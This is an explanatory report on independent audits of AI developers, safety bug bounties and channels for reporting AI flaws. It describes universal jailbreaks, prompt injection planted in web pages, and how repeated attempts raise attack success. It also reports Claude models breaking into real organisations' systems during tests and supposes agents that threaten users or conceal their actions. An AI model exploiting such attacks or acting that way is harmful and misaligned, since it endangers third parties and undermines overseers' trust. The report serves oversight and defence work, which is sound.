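Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Their agreement offers little reassurance about later models, since its main basis weakens as abilities improve.

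Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still accepted the overall rating, but someone who read only the public report would have had too favourable a view of monitoring, one of the company's main defences.

METR had much more access for its next review, published in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to thezvi, METR estimated in a companion report that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, probably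 mostly because of AI's contribution to the research.

The October and November reviews covered different risks, so greater access may not explain why METR disagreed more in November. Access also does not guarantee agreement. In May, METR (2026) found that the research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

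Even preparing for an outside assessor can uncover problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Without the planned handover, Anthropic might have taken longer to find the fourth incident.

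Several developers now give assessors inside access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined misalignment risks from AI agents working inside the companies. An assessor with access to several developers can compare their practices and pass on what works. Brundage and colleagues expect this benefit to grow as more companies take part.

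### Who audits, who pays and who controls the findings

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of leading AI systems. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had about 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues thought the field could probably provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest. They proposed training academic researchers, forming teams with accounting and security firms, and accrediting auditors. They also wanted limited legal protection for auditors, because a small firm might avoid the riskiest systems if a developer could sue it over an honest but damaging finding.

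In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the move in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought it better than no access but objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The objection is especially serious for AAL-2, because a small team can sample less of the company and has to assume more about the rest.

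SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to METR's size and also doubts its independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre hosting some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

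Payment creates another conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which before its collapse paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they examine and to receive the same fee whatever they conclude. But an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again. In other industries, rules may treat an audit firm as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. With so few leading AI developers, a firm specializing in AI audits could find that limit hard to meet.

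The authors therefore suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay for audits. They do not choose between these options, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Evidence on such reforms is scarce, but they cite a field experiment in India by Esther Duflo and co-authors. Pollution auditors reported more truthfully after a reform assigned them to factories at random and paid them from a common pool.

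Companies can also control what the public learns from an audit. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review, though they made minor changes in response to its comments. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk were not made public because, according to Anthropic, they could help other developers speed up. Readers have to trust METR's account of what those findings show.

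Brundage and colleagues would take some of these decisions away from the company. They want standard contracts, arbitration over redactions, and auditors who count an unjustified refusal of access against the company. They also propose an oversight body that could set standards and withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that inspects financial auditors. Such a body would probably need new laws. In the meantime, they would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and on existing rules such as the EU code of practice, whose signatories must seek independent evaluators.

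Audit findings can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, and METR published its second review of that report on 5 November, almost four months after that July date. By then Anthropic had released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Brundage and colleagues propose checking more often the things that change faster. Auditors would examine a company's management about once or twice a year and again after events such as a major training run or release, and would use automated tools to watch for changes in a model's behaviour. A certificate would become invalid after any change important enough to undermine it, though Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have not yet agreed how large such a change would have to be.

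## The case for bounties run by developers in confidence

Audit findings can go out of date within months, but a developer can keep a bounty open on its current model. Developers who do this treat the bounty as part of self-assessment. They recruit outsiders to attack the system, read the reports in private and decide what to change.

The main advantage is that the developer can act on what it learns. An outside organiser has to report a jailbreak and hope the developer fixes it, whereas the developer's own staff can fix it and repeat the attack. They also know which parts of the system most need testing. In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic had bounty hunters attack unreleased safeguards, while it could still change them without exposing customers. Anthropic also uses its bounty to check whether its monitoring detects attacks, which an outside organiser could not do without access to the company's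 internal records.

Developers have a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret. A universal jailbreak for questions about biological or chemical weapons is useful to anyone who reads it until the developer blocks it, and perhaps afterwards against another company's model. The test questions are also sensitive, because they show what the developer considers dangerous. Secrecy is harder to justify once a jailbreak no longer works. Anthropic forbids bounty hunters to publish any jailbreak without permission, whether or not it still works, and the only reason it gives is to protect the programme's confidentiality.

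### What four current programmes pay for

The table shows the companies' latest published terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) dates from March, the same month OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a standing programme. Google's AI programme opened in October 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists its rewards.

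| | Anthropic's model safety bounty | OpenAI's biology bounty | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What earns a reward | A new universal jailbreak that produces detailed answers about biological threats | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge | Hijacked or misbehaving agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account controls | Attacks that alter a victim's account, leak sensitive data or steal a model |
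| Who may take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | The public | The public |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | $7,500 at launch | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| General jailbreaks | Only universal ones about biology | Only universal ones about biology | Excluded, with case-by-case exceptions | Excluded |
| Secrecy | NDA, covering even repaired flaws | NDA | No NDA in the launch announcement | Hunters may publish after reasonable notice |

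Anthropic started with a smaller offer. In August 2024 it was already paying invited researchers for safety problems in its released models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was slightly too strong in saying that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* added rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as cybersecurity or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company kept the programme invite-only at first so staff could answer submissions promptly.

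The maximum bounty rose to $25,000 for a short round that Anthropic (2025) closed on 18 May 2025. Days later, the company moved the participants to a new programme for its Claude Opus 4 model. Between the 2024 and May 2025 rounds, it also held an open challenge, which paid four teams a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

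Anthropic uses a set of harmful questions to decide whether a jailbreak is universal. A technique that gets answers to the whole set probably works on other questions too, whereas a single answer may depend on how that question was worded. The current questions concern biology, and hunters try to bypass Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that follow a written list of principles about which content to allow. Hunters get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced public model with its current classifiers, and once accepted they can send in reports at any time.

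Even a hunter who gets answers to every question may not receive the full $35,000. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to score the answers for detail and accuracy, and decides at its sole discretion whether they reveal enough harmful information to count. Hunters may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal the questions, how the safeguards work, which models they tested or who else took part. Anthropic may keep, use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

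People outside the programme can report universal jailbreaks already circulating online for biological threats. Anthropic has a separate HackerOne programme for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks.

OpenAI was slower to pay for this kind of finding. When it opened its security bounty in April 2023, it asked researchers to report model safety issues through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company as saying that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". By 2025 OpenAI was making an exception for biology and chemistry. For GPT-5, it offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that got the model to answer ten dangerous questions.

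The version for GPT-5.5, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), had the same top prize but only five questions. A winning prompt had to work from the start of a new conversation without triggering moderation. The prize again went only to the first success, so someone who found a different universal jailbreak a week later had no guaranteed reward, even though OpenAI would have needed to know about that one too. The NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

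In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and dropped the end date. It may pay smaller sums for partial successes. Applicants still give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA. OpenAI stopped accepting attacks on GPT-5.5 after 27 July, which left only GPT-5.6 in scope. OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about later changes, so outsiders may not learn which newer models the hunters are testing.

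The Safety Bug Bounty mainly covers flaws in agents, AI systems that can browse the web and use other software on a person's behalf. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or message that an agent mistakes for instructions. OpenAI pays for reports of injections that make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak private data, if they work at least 50% of the time. It also pays for reports of agents carrying out forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's website, and of other potentially harmful actions by agents if the hunter can show plausible and material harm.

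A flaw must also have clear steps to fix or reduce it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. OpenAI told researchers that "the goal of this program is to reward for bug fixes". For example, it does not pay for jailbreaks that result in rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. It may still pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy.

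### Why security bounties are a separate matter

OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Because OpenAI directed model safety issues elsewhere from the start, the total is almost no evidence of how its models behave. But it shows that the company can process a steady flow of reports, averaging about 12 rewarded flaws a month over almost three years.

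OpenAI raised these security rewards in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Hunters can earn bonuses for a well-documented report, for loyalty to the programme and for testing newly launched features.

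Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* repeats OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click. The reward for it would rise from $6,500 to $51,577 with bonuses. The $172,000 maximum is also an illustration, and OpenAI has not said anyone has earned it. OpenAI's old rewards were low by its competitors' standards, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*. Researchers at Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private chats.

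The increase widened the gap between security and safety rewards. Quinn, a reporter for the news site Digit, wrote that the Safety Bug Bounty would pay at most $7,500 when it opened. If that limit still applies, reporting an exceptional security flaw can now earn about 23 times as much, and more than three times the biology prize. The two kinds of work need different skills, and few people will win the largest sums. But someone who can do both, such as a specialist in attacks on agents, has a financial reason to look for security flaws first.

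### Google's objection to paying for jailbreaks

Google pays for reports of flaws in its AI products but has excluded jailbreaks from its reward programme since the programme first covered generative AI in 2023. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, so staff find it hard to judge the harm. They also struggle to tell whether two jailbreaks are really the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. A model may also have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, so blocking all of them may be infeasible.

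Google kept the exclusion when it created its dedicated AI programme in October 2025, and it asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback tools in its products instead. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google said that a reward programme was the wrong format for problems with a model's content because the programme was meant to encourage and promptly reward reports of security and abuse issues. A jailbreak fits that purpose badly if fixing it takes months of work by people who train models, build filters and write policy. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, saying that investigating model safety issues took extensive research by specialists.

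These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they are weaker objections to a bounty on one severe kind of harm. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the possible victims are other people, so it hardly matters that the conversation took place in the user's own session. Staff can compare jailbreaks by their results on a fixed set of questions, although someone still has to decide whether a technique is new.

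A report can also help a developer that cannot block every jailbreak. If many attacks share a technique, a few examples may be enough to train a filter to recognise others of the same kind. How well this works depends on the technique, and attackers can switch to another.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both renewed their bounties and raised the rewards, which suggests they find the format workable for biology. But higher rewards are weak evidence that the bounties produce many useful reports, because a company might also raise a prize that hardly anyone is winning.

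Google has tried other ways to pay outsiders. In 2024 it planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, including how to classify their impact and spot duplicates. A grant pays for time spent on a problem, so Google would not need to decide in advance what counts as a new jailbreak. Google also holds private hacking events. At the first one devoted to AI, in Tokyo in April 2025, invited researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Google had paid a little over $50,000 in the entire first year of its generative AI rewards. The comparison suggests that a developer can get a lot from a small, selected group, though the event may also have offered larger rewards or easier targets.

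Google is much less strict than Anthropic or OpenAI about secrecy. It requires hunters to give it time to fix a flaw before they publish, but does not try to control what they disclose afterwards. Under the policy in *Expanding Transparency*, Google will also automatically publish reports to its main Google and Alphabet programme that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed before publishing, and it exempts special events and grants that may involve unreleased products.

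Google's example shows that a large company can pay for reports of serious flaws and let people read about them. It is a weaker argument against NDAs for biology bounties, because Google excludes jailbreaks, which include many of the findings that would be most dangerous to publish.

### Low payouts and rules about repeatability

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises all three companies for paying too little attention to rare but serious failures. Its author found that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities. The average payout over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum.

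The author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust. Other possibilities were that too few people knew about the programme, or that OpenAI was defining valid findings narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which is right, because OpenAI does not publish which findings it has accepted and rejected. It is also unclear how long the six rewards took to accumulate, because the post dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced its launch. A low average reward may just mean that hunters had found minor flaws.

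The criticism of the 50% rule is stronger. OpenAI applies that figure only to prompt injections and data theft, but an attacker can exploit these flaws many times. If an injection works 1% of the time and an attacker plants it where 10,000 people's agents will read it, about 100 agents will follow it, yet the flaw falls far short of OpenAI's threshold. Repetition also helps someone who wants dangerous information. A person who tries a jailbreak with a 1% success rate 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent and the company does not close the account first.

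Developers set such rules because checking rare failures takes time. If a flaw works half the time, an employee who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. If it works 1% of the time, the employee needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. Google says that when its staff cannot reproduce a report, they do not know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens only about once in a hundred tries. Small differences between versions of a model can also make a flaw disappear and return. In its separate security bounty, Anthropic pays nothing for a report that has too little detail for staff to reproduce the problem.

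A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to save staff time but a poor measure of danger. Staff can rerun a text prompt hundreds of times at little cost, though repeating an agent's work on live websites takes longer and may affect real accounts. A company could also ask hunters how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, then check the answers against its own records. Anthropic already requires hunters to test from accounts registered under their HackerOne email addresses, which should make their conversations easier to find. Staff could then confirm that a rare failure happened even if they could not reproduce it.

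OpenAI's detailed rules leave more room for rare failures than the 50% figure suggests. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", but expects the researcher to show that the result was not a fluke. This flexibility also leaves hunters unsure whether a rare but grave finding will earn anything, and someone who needs the money may choose a target with clearer rules.

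The demand for a clear remedy could discourage more important reports than the 50% rule does. An agent might very occasionally threaten its user or hide what it has done. The hunter may document this thoroughly without knowing how to prevent it, and the developer may not know either. Such behaviour could fall within OpenAI's scope as a harmful action by an agent but fail the requirement for a fix. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had proposed paying even for findings like this. A private bounty that rewards only fixable flaws gives the company an incomplete picture of how its model can fail.

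Nobody can count the reports that people decided not to send, so the size of this effect is unknown. The forum post's author suggests that companies study whether their bounties make a difference and publish examples of accepted and rejected reports with the amounts paid. The author also wants larger rewards for the most serious findings, a much lower threshold for repeatability and a way for people without a track record in the field to qualify for private programmes. Companies could make most of these changes without revealing a working jailbreak.

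## The case for reporting channels independent of developers

A developer that runs its own bounty decides who may take part, who else hears about a finding and whether the finding counts. Supporters of independent channels think no company should make all of these decisions about flaws in its own product. They also worry about people whom no bounty admits. The bounty run by xAI (now SpaceXAI) excludes problems with its models and directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS Research, wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that a model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the only response was an automated reply.

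### Standard reports, legal protection and a coordinating body

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, broader disclosure programmes that protect researchers, and a body that passes reports to every affected company. People from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and HackerOne, helped write it, so these proposals do not come only from the industry's critics.

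In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose a standard report that would name the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and identify the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, the report should also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad answer. A developer could then weigh that rate against the harm, which would help with the rare failures that a 50% threshold can exclude.

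Longpre and Appel want developers to accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers should be able to report anonymously and stay in touch with staff while the problem is being fixed, which a plain email address does not allow. Terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a broad reading can deter ordinary safety research. Longpre and Appel therefore propose a safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken its rules for testing.

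A company's promise has limits, however, because the company writes the rules and cannot make promises for another firm that has built a product on its model. Researchers may also fear losing their accounts more than being sued. A law can offer firmer protection. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, a 2016 French law protects people who report flaws in good faith, but only if they report exclusively to ANSSI, a government agency. They do not need the company's permission, but they have to rely on the agency to tell everyone else.

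The coordinating body, which Longpre and Appel call a Disclosure Coordination Center, is meant for flaws that affect several systems. A flaw in one model often appears in similar models, and many products use a model without the public knowing. The centre would send each report to the relevant developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay before publication and handle companies' requests for more time.

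### How many companies accept reports

Piao, Li and Woods measured how far companies were from this in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), the fuller version of their survey. They took lists of AI products from the market research firm Gartner and removed duplicates, which left 264 companies. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in standard website files, on bounty platforms, through web searches and on the company's own site. They found and analysed 168 policies.

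| What the researchers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors with no reporting channel | 96 of 264 vendors | 36% |
| Vendors whose policies mention AI flaws | 48 of 264 vendors | 18% |
| Policies that accept jailbreaks | 3 of the 11 that mention them | 27% |
| Mentions of harmful or insecure output that accept reports of it | 10 of 22 mentions | 45% |
| Mentions of prompt injection that accept reports of it | 10 of 14 mentions | 71% |
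| Mentions of improper access to data that accept reports of it | 9 of 9 mentions | 100% |

Only three companies, about 1% of the sample, explicitly accepted reports of jailbreaks, so the 27% does not mean that about a quarter of AI companies do. Others may accept reports of AI flaws without saying so in their policies. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had repaired a flaw that involved prompt injection even though its policy did not mention AI.

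The 36% figure also combines types of company with very different rates. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. Someone who finds a flaw in a leading model can therefore usually find somewhere to report it, but the company may not accept reports of that kind of flaw.

Explaining why they exclude AI flaws, eight companies said that reports lacked a demonstrable impact, seven that the behaviour was normal for a model, and five that such flaws were hard to reproduce. These exclusions leave out many of the problems that reach the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents linked to companies in the sample, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on media coverage, so it probably overrepresents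 newsworthy failures. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these problems through dedicated channels, though they do not argue that bounties should cover all of them.

Legal protection was also uneven. Safe-harbour clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. Policies that mentioned AI were fuller in general, so mentioning it may just be a sign of a more experienced security team. The survey ended in August 2025, before Google and OpenAI opened their public AI programmes, and could not cover private ones.

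### Sending one report to many recipients

Even a report that one company accepts may not reach others whose models have the same flaw. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran four of them, and most of the others belonged to security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone whose jailbreak works on four companies' models may have to fill in four forms, each with its own rules about secrecy.

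Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and 14 academic researchers. It showed them early versions of a new reporting tool, which security researchers tried on real flaws they had already found. Many AI researchers did not know about existing channels. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail.

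Reporters using the finished tool, also called FLARE-AI, first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the tool stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

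The tool then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, a security agency and an incident database, based on the affected system and the type of flaw. The reporter chooses among them, and the tool sends the report by email or directly into their systems. It can convert the report into each recipient's format. It can also send a developer the full technical details while sending a public database only what is safe to publish. Reporters can also download the file without sending it.

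Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe. Large companies may also find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to the tool. Above all, sending a report to ten companies does not oblige any of them to answer. Someone still has to check the flaw, find out who else has it and press for a repair.

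### What CERT/CC does for software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this work for software since 1988, according to *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. It usually advises people to contact the company first. They can ask CERT/CC for help if, for example, a flaw affects several companies and only some respond, as its *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains.

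CERT/CC passes a report to the affected companies as soon as it can. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it normally publishes the flaw 45 days after receiving the report, even if no fix exists. It may change the date, for instance if attackers are already using the flaw or the fix requires changes to an industry standard. Before publication, it may tell anyone it trusts who can help, including companies whose products are unaffected. A company that disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment can have its statement published alongside the notice.

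CERT/CC announced this deadline 12 years after the centre opened (CERT/CC, 2000). It defends the deadline by arguing that researchers who see no responsible way to disclose a flaw often publish it themselves to force a company to act. The deadline gives companies a reason to repair the flaw and researchers a reason to wait, though researchers keep the right to publish at any time.

CERT/CC has coordinated at least one jailbreak case that affected several AI companies. It notified DeepSeek on 6 March 2025 and published its notice, written by Cullen, about seven weeks later. DeepSeek was not affected, but several other companies changed their services to block the jailbreaks. The case shows that a coordinator can handle a jailbreak across competing companies, but one case is not enough to tell how CERT/CC would cope with hundreds.

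FLARE-AI now feeds reports into VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating repairs. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and the institute's AI security team review each report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a public identification number, so everyone knows they are discussing the same problem.

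CERT/CC may decline a good report for lack of time or staff, and it gives low priority to reports without a working demonstration or a proposed fix. It also warns researchers to check whether an NDA prevents them from reporting. That warning applies to people in Anthropic's and OpenAI's private bounties, who could breach their contracts by asking CERT/CC for help.

The US government launched its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July 2026 to coordinate repairs to software flaws, including the large numbers that AI can now find (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It was not set up to handle harmful answers from AI models. It mainly coordinates companies rather than ordering them to repair flaws, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts who spoke to Geller (2026)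 for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first.

### The argument against indefinite NDAs and hidden grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want jailbreaks to have something like CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. They object most strongly to non-disclosure agreements that never expire. A researcher who signs one may be unable to warn a government or another developer, or to publish even after the jailbreak is fixed. Someone who refuses to sign has no safe way to report a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological or chemical weapons, and many people publish their findings on social media instead.

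They also object to hidden grading rubrics. Developers like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, but companies have still disputed the severity of its findings and set repair dates without consulting it.

Anthropic has shown that a developer can be more open. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can report without an NDA, tell other affected companies and publish on a date agreed with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why Anthropic is stricter about biology. The US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over concerns about its cyber abilities. Anthropic may also consider biological information more dangerous, which would justify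 some of the difference.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make some changes immediately. NDAs should cover harmful outputs and complete prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or an agreed period has passed. They should also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. Companies should publish their rubrics, ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert, and share data on jailbreaks and defences with each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use it.

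In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse with four functions:

- **Taking in reports.** It would accept reports all year, check who the reporters are and use narrower NDAs.
- **Grading them.** It would apply one rubric, written with input from all the leading developers, and ask outside specialists to check serious cases.
- **Coordinating repairs and disclosure.** It would tell affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo and help companies share defences.
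- **Paying, crediting and publishing.** After the embargo it would pay the researcher, help with publication and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long repairs took.

The published figures could be the most valuable part for customers and lawmakers, who currently cannot compare how quickly companies fix jailbreaks. The figures would need careful interpretation, because a popular model may attract more reports than a weaker one that few people test.

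The participating developers would fund the rewards, which weakens the clearinghouse's independence, a problem bounty platforms already face. A levy that companies could not withdraw after an embarrassing finding would reduce the pressure on the clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from better channels. Their complaints about particular companies rest partly on their own experience, but anyone can check their description of the published NDA terms.

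### Can an embargo contain dangerous information?

Developers can reasonably object that the comparison with software fails for the most dangerous jailbreaks. When CERT/CC publishes a software flaw, users can install a fix, switch off the product or watch for attacks. The possible victims of a biological weapon cannot protect themselves by learning that a model will help someone build one. CERT/CC expects to publish sooner than 45 days when a threat is especially serious, but a coordinator should usually wait longer for a jailbreak of this kind. A clearinghouse could therefore copy CERT/CC's independence but would need a different timetable.

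An independent channel could also limit what researchers publish. CERT/CC continued to withhold working attack code when it adopted its disclosure deadline in 2000, Government Technology reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would likewise keep complete prompts and harmful outputs secret. A researcher could then announce that a jailbreak had defeated a company's biology safeguards and that the repair took six weeks, without explaining how the attack worked.

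With these limits, an embargo answers most of the objection, provided it lasts until the jailbreak no longer works. Someone would also have to check each description before publication, because a skilled attacker can learn from a general account of a technique. The hardest cases involve models whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot repair copies people already have, so some details may never be safe to publish.

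Allowing testers to report jailbreaks to governments carries less risk than allowing them to tell other developers, because AISI and CAISI already handle similar information. Every additional recipient could leak the jailbreak, but a company cannot block an attack it does not know about, and attackers may find the same one independently. Telling affected companies is therefore probably safer than staying silent, if they can store the report securely.

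The clearinghouse would become a target because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally, but an organisation that grades jailbreaks has to keep them for at least a while. The clearinghouse would therefore need much stronger security than an ordinary reporting website.

Secrecy also has dangers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic once warned that people without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell jailbreaks on a black market. They also cite online complaints about the NDA for OpenAI's biology bounty, including one from a potential tester who thought signing was "a lot to ask". We can't tell from a few comments how many skilled people stay away. But an indefinite NDA also covers information of little use to attackers, such as the number of successful jailbreaks and how long the company took to fix them.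 The risk of spreading a working attack does not justify keeping those figures secret.

### How liability affects companies' willingness to listen

A report can also create legal risk for the developer that receives it. If someone is later harmed and sues, the report may help show that the developer knew about the danger and did too little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a 2024 warning from legal scholars that developers may avoid documenting risks for this reason. A developer may therefore prefer not to acknowledge an unsolicited report, or may prefer to receive it through a private bounty with an NDA.

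They offer little direct evidence that this happens. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it later retreated from that position. This shows that the company cared about liability, but not that it ignored reports because of it. SpaceXAI's silence could equally result from a small or disorganised safety team. Lawyers do treat incoming reports as a legal matter. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* advises companies to decide when to involve counsel in handling flaws and whether to keep those discussions legally privileged.

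If an independent channel such as CERT/CC or a clearinghouse has recorded when it passed a report to a company, the company gains little by leaving the report unopened, and a court may judge the company more harshly for doing nothing. That could lead to faster repairs, but it could also make companies reluctant to join a voluntary clearinghouse, especially one whose rewards they have to fund.

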